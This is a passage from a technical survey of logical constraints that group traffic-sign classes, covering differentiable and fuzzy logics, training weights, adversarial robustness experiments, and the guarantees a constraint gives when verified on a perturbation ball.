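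In an appendix to the same paper, Ma and colleagues tested a method closer to the 2019 loss. They kept a single network for CIFAR-10, summed its class probabilities by group and added the cross-entropy of the true group to the usual loss. This extra term is −log(s), where s is the summed probability of the true group. Because the term is computed from the true group, it cannot strengthen a wrong one, whereas the DL2 loss can. They compared adversarial training on this combined loss with adversarial training on the usual loss.

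| Images with a class in the right group | Usual loss | With the group term |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.57% | 95.56% |
| Attack that raises the combined loss | 77.97% | 81.12% |
| Attack aimed at classes in the other group | 77.44% | 22.34% |

The group term appears to help against untargeted attacks, but most of the protection disappears when the attacker picks a target. Ma and colleagues do not explain this drop, and the figures come from one small network for each loss. Still, the figures suggest that measuring constraint security with a single attack can be misleading. The attack that raised a loss built on summed probabilities underestimated the violation rate by almost 59 percentage points in a network trained against that same attack.

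### Shape, colour and location

Traffic signs have features, such as shape, that are hard to alter without anyone noticing. A stop sign is octagonal, and almost no other sign is. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (Chandrasekaran, Tang and colleagues, 2019) first uses one classifier to determine a sign's shape. A separate classifier for each shape then distinguishes among the signs with that shape.

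To protect the first step, they took the shape from LiDAR, which measures distances with laser light and produces a cloud of points. Changing the colours on a sign hardly affects these points. The researchers spent about 40 hours cutting German signs out of KITTI, a set of recordings from a car in Karlsruhe, and obtained 3,138 images with matching point clouds. Their shape classifier was right on 98.01% of its test cases. To identify the exact sign, they used ordinary images from GTSRB.

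Knowing the shape helps the later step by ruling out some classes. For example, a classifier might give an image 0.6 for "50 km/h", 0.3 for "yield" and 0.1 for "80 km/h". Once the system has classified the sign as round, it discards "yield", which is triangular, and rescales the other two to 0.86 and 0.14. This widens the top class's lead from 0.3 to 0.71. Chandrasekaran and colleagues measured robustness by randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and derives a guaranteed radius that grows with the top class's lead.

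The gains were mostly small for round signs and larger for triangular ones. With the least noise, certified accuracy (roughly, the share of images that the system provably classifies correctly) rose from 77.74% to 79.25% for round signs and from 71.60% to 76.45% for triangular ones. With the most noise, it rose from 31.69% to 35.47% for round signs and from 20.41% to 32.78% for triangular ones. The average guaranteed radius grew by at most about 3%. Each figure covers only signs of one shape, and Chandrasekaran and colleagues note that the two designs had comparable certified accuracy overall.

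They also showed that a chain of classifiers is only as robust as its weakest part, because fooling any part changes the result. The shape step can be fooled too. In a computer experiment, they directly moved the points of the LiDAR cloud by roughly one to three centimetres in depth, which changed the predicted shape in 32% to 98% of cases, depending on the shape. They consider such changes noticeable and exclude them from the attacks they defend against.

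Badly chosen groups can reduce accuracy on attacked images. When a clustering program divided the ten digits of MNIST into two groups, this accuracy fell from 87.13% to 84.72%. On CIFAR-10, dividing the classes into living and non-living things raised it from 38.77% to 45.46%.

A small additional experiment used the car's position and data from OpenStreetMap, a public map. For example, a motorway has no stop signs, so the map can narrow the possible round signs to speed limits. This further increased the guaranteed radius for speed-limit signs without lowering accuracy.

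In Germany, speed limit, "no passing" and "keep right" signs are all round, so shape alone does not separate the groups in the group constraint. Colour can separate some of them, since "keep right" is blue. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) describes a simple colour detector that runs beside an ordinary classifier. It finds the sign, labels each pixel as red, blue or yellow, and takes a weighted vote. If the classifier predicts a blue sign but the detector detects red, the system raises an alarm and can pass the image to a person.

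Eykholt and colleagues tested the detector on 3,021 images of stop signs. They ran attacks with a radius of 8 brightness steps to make the classifier label each image as one of eight blue signs or a yellow one. Among the attacks that fooled the classifier, the detector still reported red for 93.53% of those with a blue target and 95.33% of those with a yellow one. These attacks were not designed to fool the detector. When the researchers searched the edges of the same perturbation ball for changes that would alter the detector's answer, the answer stayed the same on only about 75% of the images. Most of the other images were of poor quality, for instance very dark.

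### Rules about the attributes of a sign

A stop sign has several identifying attributes, and an attacker would have to falsify more than one of them consistently. *CARE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a system based on this idea. Its traffic-sign test used 12 signs from GTSRB, including the 20, 50 and 120 km/h speed limits. One network predicted the sign, and 20 others detected attributes such as "octagon", "square" and "circle". The researchers also wrote 58 rules, such as "an octagon is a stop sign" and "a 'do not enter' sign is a circle".

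The system combines the answers in a Markov logic network, a probability model in which each rule has a weight. Each way of labeling the statements true or false has a score, which is the exponential of the total weight of the rules it satisfies and the statements it makes true. If a detector assigns a statement the probability z, that statement's weight is log(z/(1 − z)). Dividing each score by the sum of all scores gives its probability.

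A rule can undo an attack, as in this example with made-up numbers. An attacker has lowered the classifier's confidence in "stop" to 0.3, but the detector still has 0.95 confidence in "octagon". The only rule is "an octagon is a stop sign", with a weight of 3.

| Stop | Octagon | Rule obeyed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | yes | 163.5 |
| true | false | yes | 8.6 |
| false | true | no | 19.0 |
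| false | false | yes | 20.1 |

The two combinations with "stop" account for 172.1 of a total of 211.2, so the probability of "stop" rises from 0.3 to 0.81. The number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of statements, so CARE uses a neural network to approximate the result.

CARE improved certified accuracy only slightly on traffic signs. Zhang and colleagues again used randomized smoothing, and measured the size of a change as the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. At a radius of 0.4, CARE had a certified accuracy of 84.4%, compared with 83.3% for the best of five other methods. At 1.2, the figures were 51.9% and 51.6%. The gain was much larger on photographs of 50 animal species, where CARE raised certified accuracy at a radius of 2.0 from 36.0% to 61.8%.

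The number of rules may explain part of this contrast, since the animal system had 1,590. Its certified accuracy at the same radius was 29.2% with only ten attribute detectors instead of the full set. The kind of attribute also matters. "Circle" is true of all three speed limits, so a rule about circles cannot distinguish 20 km/h from 120 km/h. Only a detector that recognizes the number could, and it would face the same difficulty as the original classifier.

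### Harm within a group

The sign groups are based on meaning or appearance, neither of which measures danger. The table applies the six groups from the 2024 comparison to four possible errors. Stop and priority road fit none of the other five groups, so both count as unique signs. The last column is a rough judgement and does not come from any of the studies.

| True sign | Read as | Group-level error | Possible result |
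|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 120 km/h | no | car goes far too fast through a village |
| stop | priority road | no | car crosses a junction without stopping |
| bumps | slippery road | no | car slows down anyway |
| bumps | no passing for trucks | yes | car drives over bumps without warning |

The two worst errors confuse classes within the same group. A classifier can make them with full confidence and still satisfy the group constraint, and the aimed attack of Ma and colleagues would not search for them. The least robust part of a coarse-then-fine design may well be the fine network for speed limits, where the signs look most alike.

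A cost matrix can express the difference. Zhang and Evans tested a similar case with digits. They imagined someone who forges a cheque by making a number look larger, so they set the cost of reading digit i as a larger digit j to (j − i)² and the cost of the opposite confusions to zero. Their measure was the total cost of all confusions they could not rule out, divided by the number of images. Training with this matrix, instead of treating all confusions alike, lowered the average from 2.245 to 0.947 and hardly changed the share of misclassified digits (3.39% before, 3.47% after).

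The same formula carries over to speed limits, with the difference counted in steps of 10 km/h. Reading 30 as 50 then costs 4, and reading 30 as 120 costs 81. The effect on training follows from the loss given above, because

C · exp(−J) = exp(−(J − log C))

A cost of C therefore acts like requiring an extra lead of log C between the two logits. The extra lead is 1.4 for reading 30 as 50 and 4.4 for reading 30 as 120. A designer could also set a separate cost for reading 120 as 30, since sudden braking on a motorway is dangerous.

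No choice of groups can reproduce these costs, because sharing a group is symmetric and transitive. If 30 and 50 share a group, and 50 and 120 do too, then 30 and 120 must share it. Putting limits up to 50 in one group and limits from 60 up in another would make the dangerous error a group-level error. However, a harmless confusion of 50 with 60 would also become a group-level error, and reading 60 as 120 would still count as harmless.

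One argument for groups is that they are much easier to specify than costs. Grouping 43 classes takes 43 decisions, most of which follow from the traffic code. A full cost matrix for the same classes has 1,806 entries, and the true harm of a confusion depends on the road, the traffic and what the car does with the information. Zhang and Evans found no obvious costs for their datasets and chose tasks for illustration. The group constraint also works on unlabelled images, whereas training with a cost matrix requires the true class.

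This reply is convincing for confusions between different kinds of signs, where rough categories may be good enough. It is weaker for speed limits, because a single formula can fill in the costs of all 56 confusions among the eight limits, so specifying them is hardly difficult. A designer could combine the two approaches by starting from a matrix with costs of 1 between groups and 0 within them, then adding costs for the few dangerous pairs inside a group.

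### Stickers and patches

Perturbation balls describe an attacker who can change every pixel, but each one only slightly. Someone who tampers with a real sign usually changes a small area a great deal. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which stickers on a stop sign fooled neural networks, although people could still read the sign easily. They exclude such attacks from their guarantees because the changes are too large.

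Adding a sticker can move an image far outside the ball. In a 32 × 32 colour image with pixel values from 0 to 1, a black sticker covering 5% of the image, on a white background, changes each value it covers by 1. The ball that Flinkow and colleagues used in 2024 allows changes of at most 16/255, or about 0.06. Increasing its radius to 1 would not help, because the ball would then contain every possible image. The sticker changes about 153 values, so the Euclidean distance between the original and altered images is √153, or about 12.4, while the guarantees reported for CARE on traffic signs extend to a radius of 1.2.

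A proof for a small ball therefore doesn't cover a sticker, or changes in the distance, angle and lighting at which a camera sees a sign, all of which can change most pixels by more than 16 brightness steps. But a sticker has to work from many positions as the car approaches, a difficulty that an attacker in a computer experiment avoids by adjusting each pixel of one fixed image.

A second sensor can help where the ball does not apply. Chandrasekaran and colleagues put stickers on signs of different materials and scanned them with LiDAR. A classifier labeled the camera image of a stickered stop sign as a speed limit, but the point cloud still showed an octagon, so a system that checked the shape first would have ruled out the speed limit. Like the groups themselves, this check cannot prevent confusion between signs in the same group. For example, a piece of black tape that turns the 3 on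 a 30 km/h sign into an 8 changes neither the sign's shape nor its group.

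## 2023: the constraint is applied to traffic signs

In a short research preview from 2023, Flinkow and colleagues applied the group constraint to German traffic signs to compare differentiable logics, which by then included several alternatives to DL2. These logics differ even in how they translate "and". The group constraint suited the comparison because it joins one condition for each of four sign groups with "and". On two other datasets, the researchers also compared translations of "if … then".

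### Truth values between 0 and 1

All the logics in the comparison except DL2 were fuzzy logics, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true). They suit vague statements such as "This person is tall", which might be 0.7 true of someone who measures 1.85 metres. The 0.7 is not a probability, because the height is certain and only the word "tall" is vague.

A fuzzy "and" is a function T that combines two truth values into one. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) gives the usual requirements: the order and grouping of the values must not affect the result, raising one value must never lower it, and "true and y" must have the same value as y. Many functions meet these requirements, and Flinkow and colleagues chose four.

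| Logic | Value of "x and y" | x = 0.8, y = 0.6 | x = 0.3, y = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(x, y) | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Product | x · y | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(x + y − 1, 0) | 0.40 | 0 |
| Yager (with p = 2) | max(1 − ((1−x)^p + (1−y)^p)^(1/p), 0) | 0.55 | 0.19 |

The Łukasiewicz version adds up how far each part falls short of 1 and subtracts the total from 1, replacing any negative result with zero. Yager's formula, which has an adjustable constant p, equals the Łukasiewicz version at p = 1 and approaches the Gödel minimum as p grows.

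Each "and", T, has a matching "or" with the value 1 − T(1 − x, 1 − y). To isolate the effect of "and", Flinkow and colleagues used the product version of "or", x + y − xy, with all four fuzzy logics. Their loss is 1 minus the truth value of the whole constraint.

### The truth value of a comparison

The group constraint consists of comparisons such as "s ≤ δ", and fuzzy logics usually have no rule for these. Flinkow and colleagues adapted one from *Logic of Differentiable Logics* by Ślusarz, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2023):

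truth of "x ≤ y" = 1 − max(x − y, 0) / (|x| + |y| + 0.05)

The value is 1 when the comparison holds and otherwise falls as the violation grows relative to the two numbers. "21 ≤ 20" and "21,000 ≤ 20,000" therefore have almost the same value, whereas their DL2 losses are 1 and 1,000.

Because the fuzzy version measures violations by relative size, it treats a violation near the upper threshold as milder than an equal one near the lower threshold. The paper does not discuss this effect. It also does not state its threshold, so the following example applies its formulas with an illustrative δ of 0.02. A group probability of 0.04 is 0.02 above the lower threshold and one of 0.96 is 0.02 below the upper threshold, so DL2 gives both the same loss. The fuzzy version gives "0.04 ≤ 0.02" a truth value of 0.82 and "0.98 ≤ 0.96" a truth value of 0.99.

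Combining the two comparisons with "or" gives the violation of one group between the thresholds, meaning 1 minus its truth value:

v(s) = (s − δ)/(s + δ + 0.05) · (1 − δ − s)/(1 − δ + s + 0.05)

This function peaks at s ≈ 0.19, whereas the DL2 loss peaks at 0.5. If a group has a probability of 0.25, gradient descent on the DL2 loss alone lowers that probability towards 0, while gradient descent on the fuzzy loss alone raises it towards 1. Two or more groups can be above 0.19 at once, so the fuzzy loss can push several probabilities towards 1 even though they cannot all reach it.

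### Shadow-lifting

A network usually improves one part of a constraint at a time, so a useful loss should reflect partial progress. *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks* (Varnai and Dimarogonas, 2020), a paper on robots that learn from rewards, formalizes this idea as an exact property. When a robot's task has several conditions, a common method scores the whole task by its worst condition, so improving the others doesn't change the score.

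Their remedy is a property called shadow-lifting. Suppose all parts of a conjunction have the same nonzero value. The conjunction has the property if raising any one part, with the others fixed, raises the value of the whole:

∂T(x_1, …, x_M)/∂x_i > 0 wherever x_1 = … = x_M ≠ 0

The Gödel minimum can stay the same when one part of a conjunction becomes truer. If four groups each have a truth value of 0.6 and one rises to 0.7, the minimum stays at 0.6, while the product rises from 0.130 to 0.151. In an example from Flinkow and colleagues with unequal parts, "0.1 and 1.0" ought to be truer than "0.1 and 0.2", but the minimum is 0.1 for both.

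According to Ślusarz and colleagues, DL2 and the product have shadow-lifting, while the Gödel, Łukasiewicz and Yager versions do not. The Łukasiewicz version fails only at low values. Four parts at 0.6 fall short of 1 by a total of 1.6, so the result is 0, and it stays 0 when one part rises to 0.7. Four parts at 0.9 give 0.6, and raising any one of them raises the result by the same amount.

Varnai and Dimarogonas point out that shadow-lifting conflicts with ordinary rules of logic. In particular, "A and A" can't always equal A if the grouping of parts also makes no difference. DL2 and the product let parts be regrouped but give up the rule that "A and A" equals A. If a programmer lists the speed-limit group twice by mistake, DL2 counts its violation twice.

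The property also does not determine the size of the improvement. For two parts x and y, the slope of the product with respect to x is y, so it is small when y is small. Van Krieken and colleagues note that the signal is therefore weakest when both parts are far from true, which is when the network most needs it.

### One image, several gradients

In a talk about the preview, Flinkow and colleagues used an example image whose speed-limit classes have a total probability of 0.54. Suppose the other groups have the invented probabilities in the table below, and the remaining 0.05 belongs to signs outside the four groups. For the speed limits, the truth value of "0.54 ≤ 0.02" is 0.148 and that of "0.98 ≤ 0.54" is 0.720. The "or" of the two has a truth value of 1 − 0.852 × 0.280 = 0.761.

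The last three columns show how strongly each loss raises (+) or lowers (−) a group's probability with the other groups held fixed.

| Group | Probability | Fuzzy truth value | Gödel | Product | DL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | 0.54 | 0.761 | 0 | +0.22 | +0.08 |
| Prohibitions | 0.25 | 0.590 | 0 | +0.17 | −0.50 |
| Warnings | 0.15 | 0.584 | −0.45 | −0.20 | −0.70 |
| Mandatory actions | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

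The truth value of the whole constraint is 0.584 with the Gödel minimum and 0.262 with the product. The minimum depends only on the warnings, so the Gödel loss acts only on that group. The prohibitions have almost the same truth value, and if it were 0.01 lower, the loss would raise the prohibitions instead of lowering the warnings. The product loss acts on all three groups that violate the constraint.

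This difference matters less because the speed limits gain some of the probability that the warnings lose. The worst group may also differ between images, so training can still reach every group over many images.

The Łukasiewicz version gives this image no gradient. The three violations add up to 1.06, and because this is more than 1, the truth value is 0 and small changes leave it there. Van Krieken and colleagues regard this as a severe weakness. They calculated that for n truth values drawn at random between 0 and 1, the gradient is nonzero in only 1/n! of cases, or about 4% for four values.

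The group constraint suits it much better. With δ = 0.02, no group's truth value can fall below about 0.58, so the shortfalls of two violating groups always add up to less than 1. The gradient vanishes only when three or more groups lie well inside the forbidden range. An image still provides a gradient when the network splits its probability between two kinds of sign.

For the prohibitions, the product logic and DL2 push in opposite directions because the fuzzy rule for comparisons, not the rule for "and", moves the turning point from 0.5 to 0.19. The experiment therefore isolates the effect of "and" only among the four fuzzy logics, since DL2 also uses different rules for "≤" and "or".

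### The experiment

Flinkow and colleagues trained on 90% of the traffic-sign data and gave 10% of the training images a wrong label. They wanted conditions in which the logical constraint could add something to the data. Training lasted 200 epochs, and every network lowered the combined loss

cross-entropy + λ · logical loss

where the baseline has λ = 0. The constraint applied only to the images themselves, without a perturbation ball, which came with the later experiments under attack.

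| Training | Prediction accuracy | Constraint accuracy | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 89.93% | 49.97% | 0 |
| DL2 | 88.16% | 77.25% | 7 |
| Gödel | 88.38% | 74.20% | 5 |
| Łukasiewicz | 85.26% | 78.43% | 5 |
| Product | 86.52% | 77.56% | 5 |
| Yager | 87.47% | 76.47% | 5 |

(The paper labels the product row "RC" without defining the label for a conjunction. The product is the only version in its list that would otherwise have no row.)

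Every logic raised constraint accuracy by 24 to 28 percentage points and lowered prediction accuracy by 1.6 to 4.7 points. The gain in constraint accuracy is far too large to be sampling error. The constraint added almost no computing time, because the logical loss reuses the outputs the network has already produced for the cross-entropy. An epoch took 1.1 seconds with or without the constraint, except with Yager's version, which took 1.2 seconds.

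The constraint lowered prediction accuracy here, whereas in the 2019 experiment on CIFAR-100 it raised accuracy by 2.2 points. In 2019 the constraint let the network learn from unlabelled images, but here every training image had a label. Flinkow and colleagues suggest that the constraint may contain no knowledge that helps with prediction. They also mention that obeying a constraint may conflict with ordinary accuracy, as other researchers have reported for adversarial robustness.

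The wrong labels may explain much of the baseline's low constraint accuracy. The baseline classified at least 40% of the test images correctly but violated the constraint on them. Training with cross-entropy pushes a network's probabilities toward the frequencies of the labels, including the wrong ones. If the wrong labels were spread evenly over the other 42 classes and the network matched the frequencies perfectly, it would give the true class a probability of 0.9. For a speed-limit sign, the eight other classes in the group would add 0.1 × 8/42, for a group probability of 0.919. The other three groups would get between 0.91 and 0.92. Such a network would violate the constraint on every sign in the four groups at any threshold below 0.08, even if it classified every sign correctly.

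Real networks do not match label frequencies exactly, but part of the gain probably comes from reversing the reduced confidence caused by label noise. With clean labels, the baseline might satisfy the constraint much more often, leaving less room for improvement.

The results do not clearly favour shadow-lifting, the property this part of the study was meant to investigate. The Gödel version lacks this property and has the lowest constraint accuracy, as the theory predicts, but the Łukasiewicz version also lacks it and has the highest accuracy.

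Like the 2019 experiment, this one did not count group-level errors. The network misclassified 11.84% of the test images with DL2, compared with 10.07% for the baseline. The table does not show whether the additional errors stayed within a group.

### The weight between the two losses

The weight λ sets the importance of the logical loss relative to cross-entropy during training. Flinkow and colleagues trained with each logic for the full number of epochs at 15 values of λ: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and the whole numbers from 1 to 10. They kept the value with the highest combined prediction and constraint accuracy. For the final table, they used whichever of the last ten epochs had the largest product of the two accuracies.

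At 1.1 seconds per epoch, the 15 runs take about 55 minutes for each logic. That is manageable for a small network, but Flinkow and colleagues consider the method infeasible for real applications. Shorter trial runs are unreliable because a weight that works well after a few epochs may not do so after 200. Interpolating between tested values is also risky because the effect of λ is "non-obvious, non-monotonic", as they put it in their talk, and a larger weight can produce lower constraint accuracy than a smaller one.

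Using the same λ for every logic would make the comparison unfair, because the losses have different scales. For the image above, the loss is 0.42 with the Gödel minimum, 0.50 with DL2, 0.74 with the product and 1 with Łukasiewicz. The slopes differ even more. The violation v(s) rises about ten times as steeply as the DL2 loss just above the lower threshold but only half as steeply just below the upper one, so no single conversion factor between the weights can correct for both.

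The study's "if … then" experiment shows how much a poorly chosen weight might matter. On CIFAR-10, the network had to follow rules such as "if 'dog' has a probability of at least 0.1, then 'cat' is at least as probable as 'truck'". DL2 and a fuzzy version called Kleene-Dienes both rewrite "if A then B" as "not A, or B", but constraint accuracy was 52.21% with DL2 and 72.94% with Kleene-Dienes, at nearly equal prediction accuracy. Flinkow and colleagues consider an unsuitable weight, λ, for DL2 the most likely reason. They also warn that a bad weight can make a logic that should do well look worse than one that should do badly.

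The traffic-sign results may have the same problem. Ranked by constraint accuracy, the four fuzzy logics are Łukasiewicz, product, Yager and Gödel. Ranked by prediction accuracy, their order is exactly reversed. One would expect this pattern if the logics were equally good but λ = 5 enforced the constraint more strongly in some than in others. Raising the weight for the Gödel version, or lowering it for the Łukasiewicz version, might make their results similar.

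Which logic performs best also depends on the measure. Of the five, the Łukasiewicz version has the highest constraint accuracy and the Gödel version the highest prediction accuracy. DL2 has the largest product of the two measures, 0.681, against 0.656 to 0.671 for the fuzzy logics, so Flinkow and colleagues judge it slightly better. DL2 beats Yager on both measures, by 0.7 and 0.8 points, but no other logic in the comparison is beaten on both measures by a single rival.

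Margins of this size could be due to chance. If the test images were independent, a constraint accuracy near 77% would have a sampling error of about 0.4 points. But the 12,630 images in the standard test set show only about 420 physical signs. If all the images of a sign passed or failed together, the error would be about 2 points. Training runs also vary, and the paper gives a single result for each logic. Picking the best weight and epoch also lets chance raise every result somewhat, particularly if the choice used the same images as the final score. The paper mentions no separate validation set.

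In *A Foundation for Differentiable Logics using Dependent Type Theory*, Affeldt, Bruni and colleagues (2026) argue that experiments like those of Flinkow and colleagues cannot determine in a principled way which logic is suitable. They instead used Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove properties such as shadow-lifting, and found that no logic they examined has all the desirable ones. These proofs show which losses reflect partial progress, but not how much accuracy a traffic-sign classifier would gain. A more informative experiment would train classifiers with each logic several times at every weight and plot prediction accuracy against constraint accuracy. One logic would be better than another, whatever weight a designer chose, if its curve lay higher throughout.

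## What the constraint guarantees when it holds on a whole ball

In the 2023 experiments, the constraint applied only to images in the dataset. Flinkow and colleagues concluded in 2024 that this had limited its effect on training, because a dataset may contain too few images that violate a constraint. They therefore required every image in the perturbation ball to satisfy it, with δ = 0.02 and a radius of 16/255 for the six sign groups. When the constraint holds on a whole ball, an ordinary classifier's prediction cannot change from one group to another anywhere inside it. The derivations of this result are elementary and come from the papers only where a source is named.

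### One dominant group per image

Suppose that G groups partition the classes, as the six sign groups do. Their probabilities then add up to 1. If δ is below 1/2, two groups cannot both have a probability of at least 1 − δ, because their total would be at least 2 − 2δ, which is more than 1. If Gδ is below 1, the groups cannot all have a probability of δ or less, because their total would be less than 1. So under these two conditions, at each image where the constraint holds, exactly one group, the dominant group, has a probability of at least 1 − δ, and the others together have at most δ.

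For the traffic signs, Gδ is 6 × 0.02 = 0.12, so the condition holds easily. For the 20 groups of CIFAR-100, δ must be below 0.05, because at 0.05 a classifier could satisfy the constraint by giving every group a probability of 0.05, without choosing any of them.

Hoernle and colleagues published part of this argument in an appendix to *MultiplexNet*. They point out that one group above 1 − δ forces all the others below δ, and they shorten the constraint to "at least one group is above 1 − δ". The two versions are equivalent only if the groups cannot all be below δ at once, which they do not discuss. Their example, a required probability of 0.95 for 20 groups, is exactly at the limit and works only because their inequalities are strict, since 20 numbers below 0.05 cannot add up to 1.

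Li and colleagues' constraint requires group probabilities to be exactly 0% or 100%. This can serve as a training target, but a verifier would find the constraint false at every image unless it included a tolerance.

If some classes lie in no group, there is still at most one dominant group, but there may be none. With the four sign groups of 2023 and δ = 0.02, the network's output for a stop sign can satisfy the constraint with a probability of 0.02 or less in each group. The ungrouped classes then have a total probability of at least 0.92. They behave like a fifth group with a looser threshold, and the constraint does not separate them from one another, so the prediction can change from stop to priority road without a violation.

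When the constraint holds, the predicted class must belong to the dominant group if δ is below 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of classes in that group. This is because the most probable class in the group has probability at least (1 − δ)/n, while no class outside it has more than δ. At δ = 0.02, the guarantee covers groups of up to 48 classes, which is more than the German benchmark has in total. At δ = 0.2, the prediction can fall outside the dominant group. For example, five classes with probability 0.16 each form a dominant group with 0.8, but a single class outside it with 0.2 becomes the prediction.

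### No change of group inside the ball

The perturbation ball is a box, because each pixel value has its own lower and upper limit. A straight line between any two images in a box stays inside the box.

Suppose the constraint holds on the whole ball, but speed limits dominate at image a and mandatory signs at image b. The pixel values change continuously along the line from a to b. The layers and softmax of an ordinary network are continuous functions, so the probability of the speed-limit group also changes continuously. It starts at 0.98 or more and ends at 0.02 or less, so it equals 0.5 at some image along the line. That image violates the constraint, which contradicts the assumption. The dominant group is therefore the same throughout the ball.

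Once a verifier proves the constraint on the ball, checking the original image is enough to identify the dominant group for the entire ball. If that group is correct, no image in the ball can cause a group-level error (given the condition on n and δ above), which is the constraint's main value for safety.

The argument treats pixel values as continuous, but stored images usually have 256 brightness levels. If someone checked only the stored images in a ball, the group could in principle switch between two neighbouring ones. A proof for the continuous box rules this out and covers the stored images too.

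Continuity of the classifier matters just as much. MultiplexNet has 20 versions of its output, each forcing a different CIFAR-100 group to dominate, and selects among them. Its output satisfies the constraint for every input, and therefore on every ball. But the probabilities jump wherever the selection changes, so a perturbed image can be assigned to another group without violating the constraint. Hoernle and colleagues leave robustness to adversarial attacks for future work.

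### Why samples are not enough

Finding no violation in a finite number of images does not give the same guarantee, even if an attack chose them. The classifier might assign a probability of 0.99 to the speed limits on the original image and 0.99 to the mandatory signs on an altered one. The constraint holds at both images, although the second is the kind of error it should prevent. An attack could step over the narrow region between them where the constraint fails and stop at the altered image. Constraint security, as Flinkow and colleagues defined it in 2024, would then count this image as a success for the classifier.

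A tester can close this gap with little extra computation by recording the dominant group at every image the search visits. If two images in the same ball have different dominant groups, some image on the line between them must violate the constraint. To find it, the tester runs the classifier on the midpoint. If the midpoint satisfies the constraint, one half of the line still has different dominant groups at its two ends, and the tester repeats the step on that half. The procedure must end, because a continuous function cannot jump from 0.02 to 0.98.

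### The missing label

The constraint ignores the true label, so a classifier can provably satisfy it on the whole ball by favouring the same group for every image. A classifier that always assigned probability 0.99 to the speed-limit group would have a verified satisfaction of 100% on the German test set, although only about a third of the images show speed limits. In a less extreme case, MultiplexNet satisfied the constraint on all CIFAR-100 test images but predicted the right group for only 85.4% of them.

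Training can also produce something close to the constant classifier. In another 2024 experiment, Flinkow and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with a rule about even and odd digits. If the even digits have a total probability of at least 0.6, then the even digits other than the true one must have at least three times the total probability of the odd digits. The same applies with even and odd exchanged. With four of the eight logics tested, the networks gave the even digits a total probability above 0.6 for every image, including images of odd digits. (The paper's text reverses even and odd, but its percentages imply this version.) On more than 99.5% of the test images, the attack found no violation.

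Prediction accuracy nevertheless stayed near 91%, about the same as for the baseline, which is possible because the rule is loose. For an image of a 3, a network could give "3" a probability of 0.24 and each of the five even digits 0.152. The even digits then total 0.76, more than three times 0.24, but the prediction is still "3". The traffic-sign constraint has a stricter threshold, which rules out a correct prediction with a wrong dominant group.

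To guarantee the right group, the formula has to name it. Writing g* for the group of the true class, the constraint becomes:

For every x′ in B(x; ε): s_g*(x′) ≥ 1 − δ

This version is simpler than the original because it sets one lower bound and contains no "or". For a continuous classifier whose groups cover all classes, it holds on the whole ball exactly when the label-free constraint does and the dominant group at the original image is correct. The training objective for constraints on balls in *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* (Flinkow, Capucci and colleagues, 2026) accepts the true label as an input, so this version would fit into the same kind of training.

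Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) argue in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* that a robustness loss used in training should compare the altered output with the network's current output rather than with the true label. A loss that uses the true label penalises a network that is stable but wrong, and so mixes robustness with accuracy, which the cross-entropy already covers. The label-free group constraint follows this advice, since it forces the group to stay the same across the ball, whichever group that is. However, the advice concerns the balance between two losses, and the label is still needed to claim that a classifier will not mistake a speed limit for a stop sign.

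Readers can roughly correct the published percentages. If a verifier proves the label-free constraint for 90% of the test images and the classifier puts 95% of all test images in the right group, both conditions hold for at least 85%, because at most 15% fail one or the other. If a paper reports only prediction accuracy, readers can use it in place of group accuracy, since a correct class implies a correct group.

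The label-free version is useful after deployment, when images have no labels. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) calls a classifier certifiable if a program can return, for a given input, a nonzero radius within which the classification does not change. A proved group constraint gives a similar guarantee for groups. Suppose a car receives an image that an attacker may have altered by up to ε, and a verifier proves the constraint on the ball of radius ε around that image. The clean image lies in the same ball, so the classifier would have assigned it to the same group. The attacker has therefore not changed the group, although the classifier may have been wrong about the clean image too.

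### Why it cannot hold everywhere

The set of all valid images is also a box, so if a continuous classifier satisfied the constraint on all of it, the same group would dominate for every image. A classifier that is confident of a speed limit for one image and of a stop sign for another must therefore violate the constraint somewhere between them. It can still satisfy the constraint on separate balls.

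The constraint also cannot hold with the correct group on both balls if two images from different groups differ by at most 2ε in every pixel value, however the network is trained. The image halfway between them lies in both balls, so two groups would each need a probability of at least 1 − δ there, which is impossible.

At the radius of 16/255, two pictures conflict only if no pixel value differs between them by more than 32/255, or about 0.125. Clear pictures of different signs differ by more than that. Two pictures so dark that every value is below 0.125 would conflict whatever signs they show.

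At a radius of 0.5, every ball contains the uniform mid-grey image, because no pixel value between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 away from 0.5. Whichever group dominates at mid-grey therefore dominates on every ball where the constraint holds, so the classifier can have a correct guarantee only for images of that group. On the German signs, this is at most about a third of the images, the share of the largest group, speed limits.

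Casadio and colleagues argue that a definition of robustness based on class labels makes sense only if the ball contains no true boundary between classes, and that it can become inconsistent for images near one. They expect this to be rare, because most datasets give each image a single label. The group constraint has this problem only at boundaries between groups, so overlapping balls around a 30 km/h sign and a 50 km/h sign, which are in the same group, cause no conflict.

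An image can also be ambiguous in itself. Suppose that 70 of 100 equally blurred signs are speed limits and 30 are warnings. A well-calibrated classifier, whose probabilities match real frequencies, would give the two groups 0.7 and 0.3, which both violate the constraint. To satisfy it, the classifier must give one group at least 0.98, which hides the uncertainty from any system that could have slowed the car or asked for a second image.

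### Comparison with other kinds of robustness

Casadio and colleagues compare four definitions of robustness on a ball:

- *Classification robustness*: the true class keeps the largest score.
- *Strong classification robustness*: the true class keeps a probability above a fixed value, for which Fischer and colleagues chose 0.52.
- *Standard robustness*: the output differs from the output for the original image by at most a fixed amount.
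- *Lipschitz robustness*: the output differs by at most L times the size of the change to the image.

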